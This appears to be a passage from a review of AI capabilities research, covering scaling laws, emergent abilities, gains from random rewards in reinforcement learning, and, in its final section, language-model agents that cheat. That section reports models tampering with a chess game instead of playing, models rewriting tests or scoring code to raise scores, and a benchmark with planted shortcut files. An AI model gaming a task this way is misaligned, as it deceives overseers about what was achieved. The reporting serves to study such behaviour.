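KataGo never learned about rings because they are rare, but their rarity doesn't fully explain why it loses to them. The rule for capturing stones is the same for every shape, so a beginner who has never seen a ring can still count its liberties. If KataGo's network judged groups by a similarly general method, practice on some rings should have carried over to others. But it kept losing to new variants, much as agents that could play the original Breakout failed on slightly altered versions.

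That is good evidence that KataGo's method for judging whether a group is safe is not fully general. The method is still good enough to beat professionals in ordinary games, and human players rely on it. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), when a program ignores one of its own weak groups, its opponent can be almost certain that the program has a reply ready. If the group forms a ring, that assumption can be wrong even when the program reports 99 per cent confidence.

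## Language models: abilities that appeared as models grew

The Atari agents and Go programs each trained on one game, so their developers knew which skill to test. A language model trains to predict the next piece of text, and nobody specifies in advance which other skills it should learn. Developers can forecast a larger model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, much better than they can forecast its skills.

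### Scaling laws

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 2, this probability is typically e⁻², or 13.5 per cent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss fell as they trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with N parameters and plenty of text, or a large model with only D tokens of text, they found

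L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss also fell as a power of the amount of computation, with an exponent of about 0.05. Networks of the same size had nearly the same loss even when their ratio of width to depth differed by a factor of 40.

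These laws are curves fitted to measurements, and developers soon had to revise the advice drawn from them. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that developers with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it is.

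Their formula has a separate term for each shortage:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited text. The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. The original constants implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, although the other two methods in the original paper gave about 20. The original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, which also give about 20 tokens per parameter.

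Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with roughly as much computation as Gopher, an earlier model four times Chinchilla's size. The table shows the corrected formula's results for both models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
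| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The difference of 0.03 raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5 to 13.9 per cent. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, over seven points more than Gopher. The formula does not predict the gain on MMLU from the difference of 0.03.

Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target, because a smaller model that trains for longer is cheaper to use. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. The formula is inaccurate at the extremes. For a model trained on a single token, it predicts a loss of over 2,000, but a network that guesses evenly among 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.8.

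### Few-shot learning

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The paper describes eight versions, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest had over 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2.

A user could give GPT-3 a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. After "rouge: red, vert: green, bleu:", the most likely continuation is "blue". This is called few-shot learning, although the model's parameters don't change and it keeps nothing for the next prompt.

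The training objective did not specify any tasks or examples. In hindsight, the skill would lower the loss because text is full of lists, glossaries and tables whose later entries follow the pattern of the first ones. But GPT-2 was also trained to predict text, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the behaviour as mostly absent in GPT-2. So the objective explains why a model would benefit from the skill, but not how large the model has to be to acquire it.

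Average scores over 42 benchmarks improved gradually as models grew, and they rose faster when the prompt included examples. On some tasks, but not all, GPT-3 beat systems trained specifically for them on far more examples. Participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came just from more parameters and more text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

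### Emergent abilities

Average scores over many tasks can rise smoothly as models grow, even if scores on individual tasks do not. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argued that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, which lack them. They catalogued 137 such abilities, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026). *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples.

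A recent series of models called Delphi shows the typical pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models share one training recipe and differ in how much computation was used to train them. Every model trained with fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations solved between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the problems, even though their training computation varied more than 300-fold. The model trained with 10²³ operations solved 25.9 per cent, a result that could not have been extrapolated from the smaller models' scores.

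### The mirage argument

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps are a mirage caused by the way researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability pᵏ. (This holds even if the tokens depend on one another, provided that p is the chance of getting a token right when the earlier ones were right.)

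| Accuracy per token | Whole answer, 5 tokens | Whole answer, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | almost 0 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

Accuracy per token improves steadily down the table, but the score for a 20-token answer stays close to zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets 3 per cent of answers right has a 54 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test with 20 questions.

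The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. *Metaphors for what scaling may solve*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of a process with 1,000 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds 36.8 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

A jump of this kind still matters to anyone who needs the complete answer, but a researcher could have predicted it by measuring accuracy per token in small models, extending that trend and raising the result to the power k. This works only where accuracy per token rises smoothly, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not find that it always does. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schaeffer's group left 8 per cent of the data sets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, as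 still emergent.

### Thresholds in the loss

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues replied in 2024 by plotting test results against a model's pretraining loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they had reached it with more parameters or more text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. The same was true with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct choice.

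Multiplication can't explain a threshold on a multiple-choice test, because the answer is a single letter. But a threshold in the loss is useful for forecasting only if researchers know where it is, and they find it by looking at models on both sides. The threshold also holds only for a fixed type of network and source of text. Berti and colleagues report that the link between loss and ability can disappear completely when the test material differs from the training text.

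### Models that differ only in their random seed

Most scaling curves are based on one training run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues trained many models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. In their main experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

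At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped when they became the majority.

This can create a sudden leap. Suppose that the chance of success at four model sizes is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent, and that a successful model scores 90 and an unsuccessful one 0. The average score then rises fairly smoothly, from 9 to 27, 54 and 81. But a researcher who trains one model at each size might well get 0, 0, 90 and 90 and report that the skill emerges at the third size. Another might get 0, 90, 0 and 90.

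There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller size than most single runs would suggest. Some models with three layers belonged to the highly successful group, but no model with fewer layers did. So the size at which one model acquires a skill can be well above the minimum size needed.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the view that continuous measures remove all the jumps.

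Training large models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the next experiment used two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the text, the smaller models split into two groups, one scoring near 0 and the other at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. All the larger models scored about 25 per cent or more.

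These results are weaker evidence about knowledge than they may seem. On a test with four options, a score near 0 means that the model failed to answer in the required form, and a score of 25 per cent, which guessing would produce, means that it has learned the form. The 80 copies also started with most of their parameters in common, so they were not independent models. The experiment shows that relearning a format can depend on chance, but relearning a format is a much smaller change than acquiring the ability to reason.

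A third experiment trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, as English does, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "The dog that is barking has eaten", the first rule gives "Has the dog that is barking eaten?" and the second gives "Is the dog that barking has eaten?" With six layers, most of the 80 models got every test sentence right and some got every one wrong. The models that failed had also learned a systematic rule, but not the English one. Because the training examples fitted both rules, changing the random seed was enough to change which rule a model learned.

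### Attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it gains a skill. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

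The models had to continue four kinds of text: a string that had appeared once before, a repeated word, a numbered list, and a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The researchers looked for the first copy of each model saved during training that gave the right token the highest probability. In the string task, some of the smaller models never reached this point, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also reached it earlier on average. For a given model, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose abruptly, so the jump did not come from scoring answers as right or wrong.

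The attention layers of a transformer consist of heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. Before the jump in the string task, two important heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to copy. Together, these patterns let the model find its place in the earlier string and continue from there.

To test whether the patterns caused the jump, the researchers took the last saved copy without the skill and replaced the attention patterns in some of its heads with those from the next copy, leaving all other computations unchanged. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The researchers had chosen those heads for their effect on the same prompt, which makes the result somewhat less impressive. Still, an attention pattern determines only where information comes from, so the earlier copy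 must already have been able to do most of the remaining work.

Artificial tasks gave the researchers more control. In one, a form of sparse parity, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned which inputs mattered for another output bit. In another task, the network had to attend to three neighbouring cells in a row of 512. It made no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers steered its attention towards the right cells, it began to learn after about 100. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. This may partly explain why larger models acquire skills sooner. Unlike in grokking, the training loss itself dropped suddenly in these experiments.

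Baherwani and colleagues say their findings may not apply to larger models or more sophisticated skills. They also mostly used one prompt for each task, and found that a model can master different prompts of the same kind at different times. A benchmark's overall score on hundreds of questions would not show these separate moments.

### Why the loss stays smooth

If skills arrive suddenly, it may seem odd that the loss falls so evenly. An explanation by Eric Michaud and colleagues, which Baherwani and colleagues think their results support, is that the loss combines a huge number of small jumps. Rank the skills by how often text calls for them, and suppose that the k-th skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever text calls for one of the others, and these errors add up to roughly

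1/(n+1)^(1+a) + 1/(n+2)^(1+a) + … ≈ 1/(a · nᵃ)

This is a power law in n, even though each skill is learned all at once. With a = 0.076, doubling the number of skills multiplies this part of the loss by 0.95, the same factor that Kaplan and colleagues found for doubling the number of parameters. If two skills with similar frequencies were learned in the opposite order, the loss would hardly change. A smooth law for the loss is therefore compatible with many orders of learning the skills.

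### Which jumps are real

The way tests are scored could account for most of the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, according to a count cited by Zhao and colleagues. Other jumps are real changes in what a model computes. The best evidence is for copying in the Pythia models, where researchers saw the jump in a continuous measure, found a mechanism and made the skill appear earlier by changing that mechanism. Berti and colleagues think an internal mechanism is a better test of emergence than a steep curve, and note that researchers have not applied this test to most of the 137 abilities.

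Researchers would need to train many models at each size to tell whether the size at which an ability appears is a real property of large models, and almost nobody can afford to do that with hundreds of billions of parameters. With one run per size, a jump could come from a real threshold, a lucky random seed, the scoring method, or a combination of these.

### Forecasting the next one

Forecasts of test scores have generally been less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some scores rise with model size, others level off and some fall. The paper uses a neural network to forecast scores from a model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. But earlier scores provide little information for forecasting when they are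 all close to zero.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November 2026, get around this by making the test easier. They show a model part of a worked solution, either its beginning or a version with some words hidden, and vary how much they reveal. In its simplest form, their law is

score = 1/(1 + e^−z), with z = b₁C + b₂H + b₃

where C is the logarithm of the computation and H is the share of the solution revealed. Extra hints and extra computation both raise z, so they act in the same way.

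Suppose z is −6 for a small model without hints and −4 for one with ten times the computation. The models score 0.2 and 1.8 per cent, which are hard to tell apart on a short test. If revealing half the solution adds 5 to z, the scores become 27 and 73 per cent, and the effect of the extra computation is obvious. Each tenfold increase in computation adds 2 to z, so a model with 1,000 times the first model's computation should reach z = 0, or 50 per cent, without any hints. The full law also has a floor and a ceiling.

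For the Delphi models, the researchers used a different kind of hint, combining each model's next-token scores with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score at 10²³ operations, which was 25.9 per cent, to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same models was off by 13 points, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced that error only to 12.

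Across several families of models and three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, the hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard method's worst forecast was almost 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

Random seeds affected the accuracy of forecasts here too. For Delphi, the average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over the available seeds and 10.2 points when they used only one seed for each amount of computation. The larger models in all these comparisons already existed, so nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for a model that hasn't been trained yet. The method also needs a test with worked solutions, so it can only forecast skills that somebody has already thought to measure.

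## Reasoning gains from reinforcement learning, including from random rewards

Pretraining gave language models some skill at mathematics, and a further stage of reinforcement learning then raised their scores sharply. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt per problem, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training openly. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 71 per cent on the same examination through reinforcement learning alone.

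Researchers found that one popular model improved almost as much with random rewards as with rewards for correct answers. A few months earlier, it had seemed natural to conclude that rewarding correct answers had taught models like this one to reason.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker tests the model's final answer or code and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Nobody has to judge the reasoning, but the model may learn to exploit the checker instead of solving the problem.

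DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G answers, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm works out how far each reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. This is the advantage:

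   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

4. Gradient descent makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

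The algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. Clipping limits how far it can drift. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer earns nothing extra once its probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, so the algorithm stops raising it.

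### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which it solved 49.4 per cent before this training. They varied what earned a reward and kept everything else the same.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
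|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers by the original model | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

A fair coin penalises correct answers as often as it rewards them, so the fact that most of the rewarded answers were correct doesn't explain why the coin toss worked. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, the coin rewards six of them on average and penalises the other six. The advantage doesn't depend on the answer and averages zero, so without clipping the average update is zero too.

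Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, give a more general form of this argument. If a checker makes random errors, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of correct answers it rejects)

A coin toss misjudges half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones, so J is zero. In one experiment they cite, a general-purpose Qwen model reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. When the rewards for half of the questions were reversed, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

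An individual run can still drift, because random updates don't cancel exactly. But drift should not repeatedly produce large gains, and Shao and colleagues got large gains when the chance of a reward was 0.1, 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Two other families of models, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, mostly stayed the same or got worse with random rewards. The gains also depended on the test. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

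### Clipping and the Python habit

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in clipping, which makes the average update differ from zero. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still pushes the probability down. Once it has fallen by more than 20 per cent, only a positive advantage has an effect, and it pushes the probability back up. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping can push it either way. On this account, clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to write.

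In 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program and then the program's output, which it had to predict because it could not run code. It got 61 per cent of these answers right, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent.

To test whether the habit caused the gain, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," and its score rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the scores of two Llama models by 22 and 29 points, so a model benefits only if its code is good. The habit probably doesn't explain the whole gain in Qwen. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, the switch to code would have raised the score by only about ten points. Shao and colleagues mention less repetitive writing as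 another useful habit that training can strengthen.

Shao and colleagues also switched clipping off in three ways. Random rewards then no longer helped reliably, although some runs improved, apparently by chance. In the first version of their paper, they conjectured that clipping explained the gains from random rewards, and in a February 2026 revision they give it as the explanation.

Part of the gain may only have made up for an unsuitable prompt. When the researchers put a paragraph of Latin placeholder text before each question, the model's score rose from 49.4 to 68.8 per cent without any training, nearly as much as with random rewards. Not every meaningless prompt had this effect. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores in several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and official and standardised results. They argue that training should at least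 raise scores more than a better prompt does.

### Remembered test questions

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training text. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models only the first 60 per cent of each problem.

| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
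|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 1.0% |

In one case, a general-purpose Qwen model was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. This would be hard to do unless the problem was in its training data.

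In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, which could not have leaked. Correct rewards, which here measured how close the answer was, led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

This is good evidence that the gains on MATH-500 depended on something specific to that test. It doesn't prove that memorisation was the cause, because long sums also differ in kind from competition problems, and habits that help with one may not help with the other. Contamination is also compatible with the clipping explanation. Wu and colleagues themselves argue that the tokens of a memorised answer already have high probabilities, so clipping raises them further. They disagree with Shao and colleagues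 mainly about whether training strengthened stored answers or a useful way of working.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for stored answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with a version trained on misleading rewards. After training, the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers on MATH-500 but lower probability to the full text of problem and answer, which suggests that it had not become better at predicting mathematical text in general.

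They traced the effect to layers 18 to 20, which seem to trigger the recall of an answer that later layers output. When they reset the neurons in these layers to their values before training, accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they considered leaked fell from 98 to 86 per cent. The same change made no difference on LiveMathBench, which they used as a clean comparison.

But they counted a question as leaked if the model had got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. The original model also scored 78 per cent on the supposedly leaked questions in this test, so the sorting was imprecise. In a later test they suppressed the suspected neurons only when a detector flagged a question. Of 128 MATH-500 answers that training had corrected, 109 remained correct. Yan and colleagues infer that the memory is spread over more layers, but some of those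 109 answers may not have come from memory.

### Are stronger models less easily harmed?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither explanation is sufficient. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping. The model often improved in the runs without clipping and got worse in some of the runs with it, roughly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of the tokens.

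They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is less decisive than it looks because the unclipped part points in random directions. Random pushes of size 17 typically add up to 17√n after n steps, while a steady push of size 1 adds up to n, so the steady push catches up after 289 steps. The runs without clipping are better evidence, since clipping can't have caused their gains.

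Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, proper rewards would give the correct answers a total of 8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4 points above the group average. With 14 correct answers, the total would be only 14 × (1 − 0.875) = 1.75. A model that is usually right therefore loses less from wrong rewards, and its scores fluctuate less.

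However, by their own formula, the average loss from random rewards equals this entire total no matter how many answers are correct, so nothing is left over to improve the model. The argument can explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they get better.

The experiments partly support a link between a model's strength and its gains from random rewards. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers improved with random rewards, going from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 in 100 steps without clipping, before its training broke down. A smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not improve in the same way, although it may also have been contaminated. But the original version of the Llama model and the stronger model it learned from both showed signs of contamination, so memorization could still explain the Llama model's improvement.

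Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the effect of answer quality separately from the effect of the model that learns from the answers. They trained two saved copies of an OLMo model, taken from different points in its training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy wrote the answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When the later copy wrote them, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Both copies were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so that number can't explain the difference between their gains.

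In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi concluded that the question was still open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. They also found that, of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. A peculiarity of Qwen could therefore have influenced much of what researchers believe about this kind of training.

### Random rewards as a test of the model

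The effect has a practical use even without an agreed explanation. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or otherwise misleading rewards as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If a new training method adds 20 points and random rewards add 18, the method may have taught the model very little.

Mao and colleagues use random rewards to find out what a model is ready to learn. Such rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any average gain has to come from what is already in the model, from the prompts or from the algorithm. They tested checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2's training on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

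| Text seen before the test | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | near zero | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| The same, plus 5 billion selected tokens | 13.5% | not compared here | 26.8 points |

A test score alone would not have shown most of this. Two other copies each scored 3.5 per cent before training with correct rewards, but afterwards the best run of one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run of the other reached 55 per cent.

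Because the problems were new, contamination with those exact problems can't explain the gains from random rewards. The prompt also matters. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the model's score rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in the best run. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23 per cent.

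The best runs are the least reliable part of this evidence because the researchers selected them by checking the answers, which introduced information about correctness. The averages also varied widely across 12 copies from the last phase of training. The mean change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points for only three copies. Random rewards are therefore a noisy test that needs many runs.

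### New ability, or ability that was already there?

Random rewards can't tell a model anything about mathematics, so whatever they improve must have been within its reach. Correct rewards might do the same thing more efficiently, or they might teach the model something new. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

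1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models with one attempt but worse with many. They concluded that training mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find, and also made some rarer solutions disappear.

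Two invented problems show how both results can be true. Before training, a model solves the first problem 30 per cent of the time and the second problem 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but with 256 attempts it falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

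One reply is that many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23 per cent chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts. They relied on another language model to judge the reasoning.

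Others suspected that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles for more than 2,000 steps, compared with the 300 that Shao and colleagues had used. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. Training helped most on tasks where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the trained model did no better than the original, or did worse, when both had many attempts.

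Wu and colleagues found something similar with their randomly generated arithmetic problems. Trained with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better in one attempt than the original model did in the best of 16. The Llama model they tested did not. Sixteen attempts is a fairly weak test of what the original model can do, since a model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will fail all 16 attempts 72 per cent of the time. But contamination can't account for the result, and random rewards did not reproduce it.

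The opposite happened in training where models graded themselves by majority vote. Gupta and Joshi cite results in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of the problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7 per cent, while their scores with one attempt stayed the same or rose. Training without outside information about which answers were right seems to have narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

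The distinction between new and old ability is partly a matter of degree. A language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability, so in a strict sense it could produce almost every solution before training. But if a model finds a proof once in a million attempts before training and half the time afterwards, it makes little sense to say that it could do the proof all along.

The algorithm can't easily make that leap in one step. With 16 answers per problem, the proof would appear in only about one of every 62,500 groups, so there would hardly ever be a success to reward. The algorithm can make the leap in stages if training on easier problems raises the chance of solving harder ones. This would explain why long training on varied tasks sometimes extends what a model can do, while a few hundred steps on familiar problems mostly strengthen abilities it already had.

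Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained models in their review rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Experiments at that scale can't show how much of commercial models' recent success in research mathematics is due to their much longer training.

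## Language-model agents that cheat at games and tests

A language model can usually find out what its designers want because its instructions come in words, whereas the boat in CoastRunners had no way to learn that it was supposed to finish the race. Developers now run language models as agents, which work through tasks in many steps using tools such as a file system or a web browser. If an agent scores in a way nobody intended, it may have misunderstood the task, or it may have understood what the designer meant and done something else.

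### Chess against a stronger opponent

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win at chess against a strong engine. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and some interfered with the game instead of playing it. The LessWrong post *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered, or tried to, in 88 per cent of runs and a version of o1-preview in 36 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 never did.

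The prompt may have encouraged this. The task was to win against an opponent that the models could hardly beat, and the models had access that no chess player needs. A person might reasonably have thought the exercise was a test of hacking.

The LessWrong post describes a similar experiment with several prompts. Under four of them, o1-preview tried to cheat in between 0 and 38 per cent of runs, including failed attempts. When the prompt told models to succeed at all costs, o1-preview tried in 80 per cent of runs and o3 in 98 per cent, but Claude 3.5 still never did. Models tried to cheat least often when the prompt directly asked them not to. The wording therefore matters a great deal, but it can't explain why models given the same prompt behaved so differently.

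METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the newest models changed the tests or the scoring code in its programming and research tasks to get higher scores. Unclear instructions are a poor explanation here too, because METR had tried out the tasks on people and on AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

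Researchers have mostly detected cheating by reading records of what an agent did, or by asking another model to read them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) made detection automatic. It added a simulated file system containing hidden shortcuts to TextArena, a collection of text games. A program registers whenever an agent uses a shortcut. In single-player games, the shortcut is a file containing the solution or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it is a file that reveals the opponent's instructions or one that inserts text into what the opponent reads.

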